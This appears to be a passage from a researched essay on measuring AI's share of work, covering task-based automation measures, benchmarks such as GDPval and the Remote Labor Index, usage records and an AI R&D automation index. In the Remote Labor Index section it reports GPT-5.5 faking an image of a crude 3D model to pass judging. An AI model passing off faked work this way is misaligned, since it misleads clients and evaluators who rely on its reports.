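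The features of jobs did change, becoming on average about a third of a standard deviation more suitable for automation. Hanson (2019), in *Automation As Colonization Wave*, compares this to settlers moving across a continent, who clear land near existing farms because they need neighbours to trade with. Once a warehouse puts barcodes on its boxes so that a machine can sort them, counting the boxes by machine becomes easier too. On this account, automation can keep spreading for decades without any new technology, so a rise in the share of tasks automated in a given year may partly reflect the spread of old inventions rather than that year's progress in AI.

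The flat average is the weakest of the findings. *Automation*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, concedes that standards for what counts as automated may have drifted, in which case automation may have increased greatly. A bookkeeper in 1999 might have called her job highly automated because she used a spreadsheet, while her successor, with a better spreadsheet, might call it slightly automated because everybody has one. The data are also sparse, with fewer than two reports per job over twenty years. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020) explains that each annual release of O*NET updates only about a hundred occupations and carries over old ratings for the other eight hundred.

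Jobs whose ratings rose did not, on average, change in pay or employment. Scholl and Hanson concluded that workers would have little to fear from an automation revolution, but their data are weak evidence for this because, by their own account, no such revolution occurred in the two decades they studied. An average of zero can also hide large effects that cancel out. Autor and Thompson find that automation raised wages and reduced employment in occupations where it removed the tasks that take little expertise, and lowered wages and raised employment where it removed the expert tasks. For example, if a shop's software takes over shelf labels, the remaining work is harder and fewer people can do it, whereas if it takes over pricing decisions, almost anyone can do the remaining work.

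In a May 2025 update to *No Recent Automation Revolution* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that, according to Scholl, five more years of data made little difference. More recent surveys, which asked a different question, show a rise. SHRM counts a job as highly automated if machines do at least half of its tasks. SHRM's *AI's Wake-Up Call* put 15.1% of American employment in that group in 2025, and SHRM (2026) put the figure at 20%, based on a survey from that spring. That is a large rise for one year, but two surveys are too few to establish a trend. The measure also depends on the threshold, so it rises when a job goes from 45% to 50% automated but not when one goes from 50% to 95%.

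### What employers report

For *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,000 employers in late 2024, which together had 14.1 million workers in 55 economies. The employers estimated that people do 47% of their companies' work tasks mainly on their own, technology does 22%, and people and technology do 30% together.

The machine share in this survey is 22% if joint work counts as human work, 52% if it counts as machine work, and 37% if it is split evenly. As with the excavator and its driver, the work itself doesn't determine which figure is right. The choice changes the share by more than employers expect it to change over the next five years.

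Employers expect people alone, technology alone, and the two together to do nearly equal shares of tasks by 2030. The share done by people alone would fall by almost 15 percentage points, with about four fifths of that going to technology alone. In insurance and telecommunications, employers expect over 95% of the decline to come from automation, while in health care and government they expect nearly half to come from people and machines working together.

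These are estimates by managers, few of whom are likely to have measured anything, and their forecasts can change quickly. In the 2023 edition, employers expected moderate growth in jobs for graphic designers. Two years later, they ranked the job just outside the ten fastest-declining.

The report also warns that its percentages don't measure how much work gets done. If the monthly output of a translation agency's software rises from 1,000 pages to 3,000 and that of its translators rises from 1,000 to 1,500, the machine share rises from half to two thirds even though the translators also produce more.

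### Fixed and updated lists

Employers said that technology did 22% of tasks at about the time the language model's figure for American business was 81%. The two figures cover different countries and define automation differently, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in the lists of tasks. Jones and Tonetti's list must contain only work that existed in 1950, including work that no person has done for decades. Employers think of what their companies do now. A telephone company's manager is unlikely to count connecting calls as a task that machines do, though in 1950 the company employed many operators to do it.

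O*NET ratings have the same bias, but more strongly, because they ask about a worker's current job. A welder whose plant brings in robots may become a machine inspector, and he would then rate the inspecting rather than the welding. *Degree of Automation* on Singulariki, an unofficial site that displays O*NET data, gives an average rating of 2.08 out of 5, close to "slightly automated".

The count depends on which tasks are on the list. For example, a made-up economy starts with 100 tasks, half done by machines. Every decade, machines take over 10 of the original human tasks, and people take on 10 new ones. One statistician keeps the original list. A second adds every new task and never removes any. A third adds the new tasks and drops the 10 that machines have been doing longest, because nobody thinks of them as work any more.

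| Machine share of tasks | Start | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 50% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| New tasks added, none dropped | 50% | 55% | 62% | 67% |
| New tasks added, oldest machine tasks dropped | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All three lists describe the same economy. After fifty years, 100% of the tasks on the original list are automated, although people still do 50 tasks, as many as at the start. The original list can't show any automation after that point. The third list would never show any, however long the process continued.

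The machine share of physical work approached 100% long ago. A labourer can sustain about 75 watts of mechanical work through the day, and a horse about ten times that, so a man ploughing with two horses supplies around 5% of the power. With a 75-kilowatt tractor, the driver would supply only 0.1% even if he worked as hard as the ploughman, and a tractor ten times as powerful would raise the machine's share only from 99.9% to 99.99%. These shares also depend on whether the statistician counts horses as machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo date the acceleration of farm mechanisation to the arrival of horse-drawn equipment, so by this measure much of the change happened before the tractor. Yet the language model classified less than half of farm tasks as automated in 1950, and at its estimated rate of 2% a year, machines have since taken over about three quarters of the rest. A measure based on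 physical power would have missed nearly all of that, because tasks such as choosing seed or spotting a sick cow take hardly any power.

*New Frontiers* (2023), a study of new kinds of work in the United States since 1940, argues that as farming, textiles and mining shed workers, the range of things people did for a living grew in fields such as medicine, software, entertainment and personal care. Economists, it says, have mostly treated the set of human tasks as finite and static, which makes automation seem to leave people with less and less to do.

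Jones and Tonetti's broad definitions are meant to keep the list from going out of date, and for a task like tilling the soil they work quite well. "Care for the sick" is also an old task, but in 1950 it didn't include reading an MRI scan or matching a kidney to a recipient. To estimate what fraction of it is automated, someone still needs a list of everything it involves, either in 1950 or now, so the same choice of list has to be made within each broad task.

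It may be better to track the rate at which machines take over tasks than the level they have reached. In the made-up economy, people have 50 tasks at the start of each decade and lose 10 of them to machines, so the rate is always 20%, whatever has happened to the tasks on the old list. Statisticians could draw up a new list of human tasks each decade and measure what share of them machines had taken over by the end of it. This series would have no ceiling, but it would no longer measure a share of output, and it would require new judgements every decade.

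### Count, hours, wages and value

A list of tasks still doesn't determine how much each one should count. Suppose software now does three of a small accounting firm's five tasks. The table gives each task's weekly hours and pay before the firm bought the software, and its cost today.

| Task | Who does it now | Hours before | Pay per hour before | Wages before | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
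| Enter receipts | Software | 40 | $20 | $800 | $70 |
| Add up accounts | Software | 30 | $20 | $600 | $50 |
| Send reminders | Software | 10 | $20 | $200 | $30 |
| Check for errors | Person | 10 | $35 | $350 | $350 |
| Advise clients | Person | 10 | $100 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Software does 60% of the tasks by count. Its share rises to 80% when tasks are weighted by the hours people used to spend on them, because it took over the most time-consuming work. Its share is 54% when tasks are weighted by the wages the firm used to pay for them, because the time-consuming work was badly paid. Its share is 10% when tasks are weighted by what the firm pays for each one today.

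The hours used as weights have to come from before the software arrived. This week's timesheets show no time spent entering receipts, so weighting by current hours would give software a share of zero. Any task share weighted by current employment has the same problem, because automation removes the hours that would have counted toward the automated share. Old weights avoid this but, like old lists of tasks, become less relevant every year.

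Weighting tasks by their current cost keeps the figure up to date but turns it back into an income share. If the price of the software halves, its share drops from 10% to about 5%, and a price increase would look like automation.

Jones and Tonetti weight tasks equally because their economic model requires it. The model already accounts for a task's importance in how productive people and machines are at it. But an equal count depends on how work is divided into tasks. If the accounting firm splits "enter receipts" into opening the envelope, reading the amount and typing it in, software's share rises from 60% (three of five tasks) to 71% (five of seven). For partly automated work, Jones and Tonetti's instructions let the language model decide how to divide the tasks.

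## Tests and ratings of what machines could do

The share of tasks that machines could do is the closest modern equivalent of Nilsson's employment test because, unlike a count of the tasks machines already do, it includes abilities that nobody uses. Researchers estimate it either by rating written descriptions of tasks or by giving AI systems real work and judging the results.

### Ratings from task descriptions

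In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could entirely take over each of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702 occupations, based on features such as how much originality or manual dexterity each required. The 47% is the share of jobs in occupations whose estimated chance of automation was at least 70%.

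*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three colleagues, rated tasks instead of whole occupations. It counted a task as "exposed" if a language model would at least halve the time it takes a person, with no loss of quality. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 applied this test to task descriptions from O*NET. They rated about 15% of tasks as exposed if people used the model on its own, and 47% to 56% if people also had software built around it. Much of that software didn't exist yet, so the raters had to imagine it. Exposure is also a much weaker standard than automation. A lawyer who uses a language model to summarise a contract in two hours instead of four still spends two hours on an exposed task.

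Later estimates depend just as heavily on the rule for what counts. *The Iceberg Index* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, breaks occupations into skills. It counts a skill as automatable if language models can use existing tools to perform the relevant tasks, and finds that such skills account for 11.7% of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion. This rule doesn't consider how well a model uses the tools, so scheduling counts as automatable if a model can operate calendar software, even if it regularly books two meetings for the same hour.

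*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, treats a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half of its activities. By this definition, exposed jobs account for 40% of labour income. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used an exposed share of 19.9% of GDP, although both figures are based on the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, found published estimates ranging from 18.5% of tasks in advanced countries to 68% in the United Kingdom. The highest figures came from a study that rated the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks.

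The same ratings can give very different figures depending on whether they are measured by jobs or by pay. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) went through O*NET by hand and picked out 420 tasks that a computer vision system might do, such as checking products for defects. At least one of these tasks appears in 36% of jobs in American businesses outside farming, but together they account for only 1.6% of pay.

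These figures don't rise when a developer releases a better model unless someone repeats the ratings. The ratings are also hard to check. Svanberg and colleagues tested how well various scores predicted differences in unemployment risk between American occupations from 2010 to 2020. Frey and Osborne's score explained about 0.1% of the variation, and most of the others explained less than 3%. The computer vision measures explained 10.9%, which is suspiciously high given that vision tasks account for so little of anyone's pay, and may reflect other features of the jobs. But testing machines on the work itself is more informative than comparing ratings with unemployment, because a machine that can do a job doesn't necessarily put anyone out of work.

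### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind, *GDPval*, at OpenAI. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. From each sector they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, counting an occupation as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim from two investigators' notes.

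Experts in the occupation scored each model by comparing its work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. The graders could sometimes guess from the style, and work by the model Grok occasionally identified it by name. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

At the launch in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score. Graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better. By February 2026, the best score was 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, according to the Epoch AI research report *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

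These percentages measure how often a model's work beat or matched an expert's, not the share of tasks the model can do. If two equally good experts were compared, each would win half the time, or somewhat more than half if ties counted as wins. A score of 47.6% therefore means that Claude's work was nearly as good as the experts', and a score of 74% doesn't mean that AI can't do the other quarter of the tasks. Nilsson asked whether machines could do a job *acceptably*, and a report that loses to an expert's may still be good enough to send to a client.

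Despite its name, GDPval doesn't measure a share of GDP. The public set has five tasks from each occupation, so every occupation counts equally, whatever its workers earn in total. The tasks take professionals seven hours on average, but half of the 220 public tasks take 2.34 hours or less, according to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026). That paper also describes 83 additional tasks from 36 more occupations, but these aren't weighted by GDP either.

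Each task comes with complete instructions and any files the model needs, so the model doesn't have to work out what a client or manager wants, as people in many jobs do. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions gave less context. The researchers also excluded physical work, conversations with colleagues, proprietary software and work that relies heavily on unwritten knowledge. Some tasks have become easier with age because a model with web access can look up what happened. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks are written as if from a date that has now passed, such as one that asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025.

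### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built their test from paid work that people had already done. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and had a median price of $200. One was a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, and another was an arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain" for specified instruments.

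An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished project. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The project counts as automated if most evaluators judge that the agent satisfied the brief at least as well as the freelancer did, and that "a reasonable client" would accept the result. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, although they spent an average of only 11 minutes on projects that had often taken days to complete.

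When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. These were mostly cheap projects, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. Agents delivered corrupted files, left out parts of the work, or produced an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

By July 2026 the best result was about six times as high. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on only 218 projects because American export controls interrupted the evaluation. If the model had failed every missing project, its rate would still have been 14.6%.

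This increase came partly from better models and partly from more time and better equipment. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics chip when they needed one, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget was spent. A better-equipped human freelancer would also finish more projects. But the newer setup is more relevant for predicting what a firm could automate, because firms can buy the same equipment.

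The automation rate doesn't account for the agent's cost. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 for each project, so a project could count toward the rate even if Fable 5 spent $150 on work that a freelancer did for $100. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate "autoflation", the percentage fall in the cost of completing all the projects when a client always chooses the cheapest successful method. Suppose freelancers charge a client $100, $300 and $600 for three projects. If an agent can complete only the first project, for $10, the total falls from $1,000 to $910 and autoflation is 9%. If the agent costs $150, autoflation is zero, though the automation rate is one third in both cases.

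Human judges make the test expensive, but automated judges aren't yet a good substitute. The Center for AI Safety tuned an AI judge to match human verdicts on older models, then tried it on newer ones. The AI judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human judges gave it. In one project, GPT-5.5 had built a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of it. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which current agents do unreliably.

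### Why the scores are so far apart

Brand and Burnham also looked at APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor. The three tests of paid digital work gave very different results in the same month.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Mostly research and writing, in 44 occupations | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | Mostly design, video, audio and other multimedia |
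| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Source of tasks | Written by experts | Written by experts and made hard for AI | Past freelance projects |
| Method of judging | Experts compare unlabelled work | AI checks a list of required facts | People compare with the freelancer's work |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The evidence that task length explains these differences in scores is weak. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet its best score is far below GDPval's. In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as tasks took people longer. Current models finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still struggle to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

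The type of work probably explains more. Models handle text better than images, sound and 3D shapes, and the Remote Labor Index consists mostly of projects that evaluators can judge by eye or ear. Even so, agents succeeded at some report writing, logo design and sound effects when the index launched. Task selection also raises scores on GDPval, which leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. APEX-Agents restores some of that difficulty by hiding the relevant documents among irrelevant ones.

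Completing a whole project is also much harder than completing any one part of it. Suppose each project has ten parts, and a client will accept the result only if every part is right. If an agent gets each part right 70% of the time, and mistakes in one part don't affect the others, it completes only 2.8% of projects. At 83%, it completes 15.5%. A fairly modest improvement on each part could therefore produce an increase as large as the one in the Remote Labor Index between October 2025 and July 2026. The completion rate could also stay near zero for years while agents steadily improved.

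Tests that give partial credit produce higher scores. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff at Epoch AI gave models some of their own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results against their own standards. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. In an earlier attempt that February, AI had failed every task that one of the organisation's researchers tried to hand over. The average mark of 65% doesn't mean that the models could take over 65% of the work, since a report that earns two thirds of the marks may be useless until someone fixes the rest.

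There is no neutral way to combine such results into one share of tasks that machines could do. Weighting GDPval and the Remote Labor Index equally would have given 39% in February 2026, but neither test covers physical work, and nobody knows the right weights even for digital work. Each test is more useful for tracking progress on a fixed set of tasks. Developers could train models on GDPval's 220 public tasks, which makes a rising score harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects private for this reason.

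### Which tasks are worth automating

Svanberg and colleagues asked how much of the work that computer vision could do would be worth automating. In one example, a small bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that spotted spoiled food could save the bakery about $14,000 a year. But a typical system costs $1,765,000 to develop and about $243,000 a year to maintain. Even with free data and computing and a small engineering team, the system would cost $165,000 plus about $123,000 a year.

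With the paper's five-year lifespan and 5% discount rate, a firm would need about 55 bakers to justify the cheap version and about 220 to justify the full one, counting only wages, before paying for data and computing. So a supermarket chain might automate the task while a village bakery didn't, even though the system could do it equally well in both.

Svanberg and colleagues found that only 23% of what American businesses pay for vision tasks, or 0.4% of all pay, went to work that firms would find worth automating. With free data and computing and minimal engineering, the figure would be 49%. Changing any one cost assumption raised it to 33% at most, and a system worth twice as much as the worker it replaced would raise it to 30%. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* puts the share of vision tasks that are technically feasible to automate at 80%, so cost explains most of why the figure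 is as low as 23%.

The profitable share also depends on how economists model the decision to automate. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, models vision tasks again but lets firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. Firms often stop before full automation because getting a system from good to nearly perfect can cost far more than making it good. In this model, about 11% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating at the level of individual firms, down from 23% in the earlier estimate, although computer vision surely hadn't got worse.

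Both groups find that the share is much higher if many firms can use the same system. A company that sells food inspection to every bakery in the country has to develop the software only once. Large language models are closer to this case than the custom-built systems in the 2024 paper, because millions of customers share a single model.

### From tasks to output

Acemoglu multiplied four numbers to turn such estimates into an effect on output. The product of the first two is the share of GDP in tasks where AI would be profitable within ten years, and the product of the other two is the average cost saving in those tasks. He relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, which applies to small improvements. It implies that if a task accounts for 5% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, total productivity rises by about 0.5%.

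Acemoglu took 19.9% as the share of GDP exposed to AI. He then applied the 23% that Svanberg and colleagues had found for vision to AI in general, which leaves 4.6% of GDP. For the saving in labour costs he used 27%, the average of one study of writing and one of customer service. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of these tasks in his calculation, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he lowered his estimate to under 0.53% to allow for harder ones.

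Aghion and Bunel used the same formula and got a result about ten times as large. They objected that the 23% figure assumes the cost of AI won't fall for ten years and covers only computer vision. If computing gets 22% cheaper each year, as it had recently, the profitable share reaches about 50% within a decade. They also chose a higher exposure estimate and added a study in which programmers worked much faster with AI.

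| Step | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share in these tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.1 |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **10** |

The gains average about 0.07 and 0.68 percentage points a year over the decade. Other combinations of the figures that Aghion and Bunel consider plausible give between 0.07 and 1.24 points. The exposure rating is the largest single source of disagreement, and their 60% is particularly uncertain because it is a share of tasks that they use as a share of GDP, assuming that exposed tasks aren't concentrated in a few sectors. Their objection to a constant 23% is stronger, since a ten-year forecast should allow for falling prices.

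They made a separate estimate of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year by assuming AI will raise growth as much as digital technology did in the United States or electricity did in Europe. That method uses no information about what AI can do. Neither of their estimates accounts for AI speeding up research.

### Which steps measure AI

Only the exposure step tries to measure AI's abilities on their own, and it relies on subjective ratings of written descriptions, made by people or models. The cost saving depends partly on AI, but the estimate comes from a few early studies of particular workers using particular tools. The labour share is a fact about the economy. The profitable share depends on wages, the price of computing and the size of firms, as the bakery example shows.

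Multiplying the results of the first two steps gives the share of GDP in tasks where firms would find it worth using AI, which is 4.6% with Acemoglu's figures and 30% with Aghion and Bunel's. This is the calculation's closest equivalent to a machine share of output, but it includes tasks where people would still do much of the work, and it doesn't measure how much of the income would go to machines.

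The final productivity figure is an even worse measure of capability. If every task in the economy were exposed to AI and Acemoglu's other three numbers stayed the same, productivity would still rise by only 3.3% over ten years. Those numbers would change, though, because AI that could help with every task would probably save more than 27% on many tasks and be worth using in far more than 23% of tasks. Holding the numbers fixed leaves out this change, and Hulten's theorem is unreliable for changes that large anyway.

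The profitable share should partly reflect gains in generality. Much of the cost in the bakery example comes from adapting a system to a single task. A model that could learn to spot spoiled flour from a short instruction would need little adapting, so more bakeries would find it worth using. But cheaper computing or a merger between bakery chains could also raise the profitable share, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI has become more capable.

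## Records and surveys of AI in actual use

Companies that sell AI can see which tasks people use it for, including tasks that experts never thought to rate. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes some of the most detailed such records. They cover thousands of tasks, but calculating the machine share of output also requires knowing how much work people do without Claude. Surveys of workers and firms provide some of that information.

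### The Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people use Claude for. Anthropic's January 2026 report explains that most of the figures come from asking Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts. One question is which task in the O*NET database best fits the conversation. O*NET describes nearly 20,000 tasks, so Claude starts with broad groups and narrows the choice in steps. If someone asks why a program keeps crashing, Claude might choose computing, then software maintenance, and finally correcting errors in programs.

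Conversations are also classified by how much of the task the user handed over. A conversation counts as "automation" if the user gives Claude a task and contributes little else, either through a direct order, such as translating a document, or through a feedback loop, such as asking for an edited email and then for a more casual version. It counts as "augmentation" if the user works through a draft with Claude, asks it to explain something, or has it check their own work. A small difference in what the user does can change the category, even if the resulting email is the same. Someone who asks twice for a more casual version is automating, while someone who rewrites the opening and asks for comments is augmenting.

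In the first report, in early 2025, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues classified 43% of conversations as automation and 57% as augmentation. By Anthropic's September 2025 report, automation had reached about half of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat website. It made up 77% of business use through the API, which lets companies connect Claude to their own software. Augmentation on the website then rose slightly, to 52% in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. That left at most 47% for automation in February. Anthropic's March 2026 report also found a small shift towards augmentation in API traffic.

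The automated share of chats was at most four percentage points higher in February 2026 than in the first report, although Anthropic had released several much more capable models in between. One likely reason is that the most automated work moved elsewhere. Coding was still the top use in February, at 35%, but The Decoder reports that it was shifting to the API, where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, makes up a growing share. Suppose 50 of 100 conversations on the website are automated. If 20 automated coding conversations move to Claude Code, 30 of the remaining 80 are automated, so the website's automated share drops from 50% to 38% even though Claude is doing the same work as before.

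The latest edition, Anthropic's June 2026 report, rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions average 0.37 points higher than other conversations, and about two thirds of the gap comes from people delegating more when doing the same tasks. For example, the median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds in the chat products, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Claude Code users choose the most capable models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remains when both groups use Sonnet models. How much people delegate therefore depends partly on the product's design, and a company could raise its automation share by changing that design.

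### What one company's records leave out

Every conversation in the index involves AI, so the automation share is a share of AI use. If an office uses Claude for 2% of its work and half of that is automation, Claude has automated 1% of the office's work. The index would give the same 50% if the office used Claude for 40% of its work.

Matching a conversation to a task doesn't show what job the person has, or whether they have one. A tenant who asks Claude to check a lease would probably count under a lawyer's task, though no law firm has lost any work. Around 35% of chat conversations are personal on weekdays, and nearly half are at weekends. Anthropic's users are also unrepresentative of the workforce. People in computing and mathematical occupations make up about 30% of respondents to its 2026 user survey, but 4% of American employment. Firms that use a rival's model instead don't appear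 in the data.

The index also counts long and short conversations equally. In June's data, conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. In a day with one app-building conversation and nine explanations, app-building would account for 10% of conversations but more than 60% of tokens, and neither share measures the value of the results.

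Some of these problems have partial fixes. In January 2026 Anthropic estimated how much of each occupation Claude can perform, weighting tasks by their importance and by how often Claude succeeds at them. By this measure, Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects, though it succeeded less often at tasks that take people longer. This is better than counting a task as covered because someone once asked for help with it. But Claude judged success from the transcripts, which don't include what happened when the work was later used.

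The June report asked users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year. Their estimates of what AI can do today were consistently higher than the shares Anthropic observes in its records, perhaps because the survey reaches heavy users. People with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. People who delegate more gave higher estimates. Anthropic can't tell whether delegating taught them what Claude can do or they delegated more because they already thought it was capable.

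### Surveys of workers and firms

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming track generative AI use through a survey of American adults that doesn't depend on any one AI company. In August 2025, workers spent 5.7% of all work hours using generative AI, up from 4.1% in November 2024. These averages include people who never use it. The time people said it saved them came to about 1.6% of all work hours.

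Those percentages measure different things. People still do much of the work during an hour spent with a chatbot, so counting the whole hour as machine work would overstate the machine's share. Time saved comes closer to measuring what would be lost without AI. If people now do in 100 hours what would otherwise take 101.6, AI contributes about 1.6% of the work in that sense. This measure leaves out improvements in quality and work that nobody would have attempted without AI's help.

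People may also misjudge the time they save. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The group was small and the tools are now old, so most workers may not be wrong by as much. The result is still a good reason not to read much into a change of half a percentage point.

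The US Census Bureau surveys firms instead of workers. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey used to ask whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services in the past two weeks. In November 2025 the bureau changed the question to cover use in any business function, and the share answering yes rose from about 10% to about 18%. A bakery that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Most of the jump presumably came from the wording, so a chart that joins the two series would overstate the growth in adoption.

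Even a consistent series of this kind measures diffusion, or how widely a technology has spread among its users. A firm where one person uses AI once in two weeks counts the same as a firm where AI does all the accounting. If every firm answered yes, the share would reach 100% and could not rise further, even if machines took on more work.

### Code written by AI

Software has the highest measured machine share. For a study in Science, researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. By the end of 2024, AI was helping to create around a third of new software functions in the United States, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but only experienced ones became more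 productive, so a count of AI-written functions would have been highest among the programmers AI helped least.

AI companies report the share of their own code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed, and by April 2025 he put the share above 30%. Anthropic's June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, examines how far AI is speeding up its own development. According to a passage reproduced on the link blog skybrian, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main programs in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

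These two figures suggest that most of Claude's code adds to what engineers write rather than replacing it. An engineer who wrote 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all by hand, would produce 800 at eight times the output. The engineer would still write 160 of those lines if Claude wrote 80%, and 100, the same as before, if Claude wrote 87.5%. This is rough, because the typical engineer may differ from the company-wide average and people now get code written in different ways, but it shows how the machine share can rise from almost nothing to over 80% with little replacement of human work.

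Extra code isn't necessarily useful. Anthropic itself cautions that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, as The State of AI points out. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has guessed on its blog that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. An engineer might have Claude write a thousand lines of code to build a chart for a single meeting, when she would never have spent two days building it herself. Those lines count as much as a thousand lines of the program that trains the next model.

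### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Writing code is only part of AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, including watching training runs for faults and keeping large clusters of chips working. O*NET is too coarse for this, since one of its tasks for computer scientists is simply to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI rates each task by how much current AI automates it:

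| Level | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasionally convenient, without changing how people do the work |
| 2, "assists" | Speeds up or improves parts; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3, "collaborates" | Does large pieces under close direction |
| 4, "leads" | Does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises and approves |
| 5, "autonomous" | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

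In September 2026, Anthropic applied this scale to its own AI research and development in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to the company's R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% was at "collaborates" or above, and that none of the measured work had reached level 5.

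The index rose from 1% to 26% in six months, but it depends on a threshold. If a quarter of the work moves from level 3 ("collaborates") to level 4 ("leads") and nothing else changes, the share that Claude leads rises by 25 percentage points, while the average level rises by only 0.25. Much of that work may already have been close to level 4 in February. The step from level 3 to level 4 still matters a great deal to a company, because one person can supervise several tasks but can closely direct only one or two. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, far more than its staff could have directed step by step.

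Like any count of tasks, the share depends on how much weight each piece of work gets. Anthropic builds the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, so the index also depends on what people write down.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Epoch AI calls even its own ratings quite subjective, and Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model might overrate its own part because the records describe its work at length and the engineer's decision in one line. Replacing the rating model with a newer one could also change the figure even if the work stayed the same. Having outsiders rate a sample of the same records would be a simple check, and Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its data.

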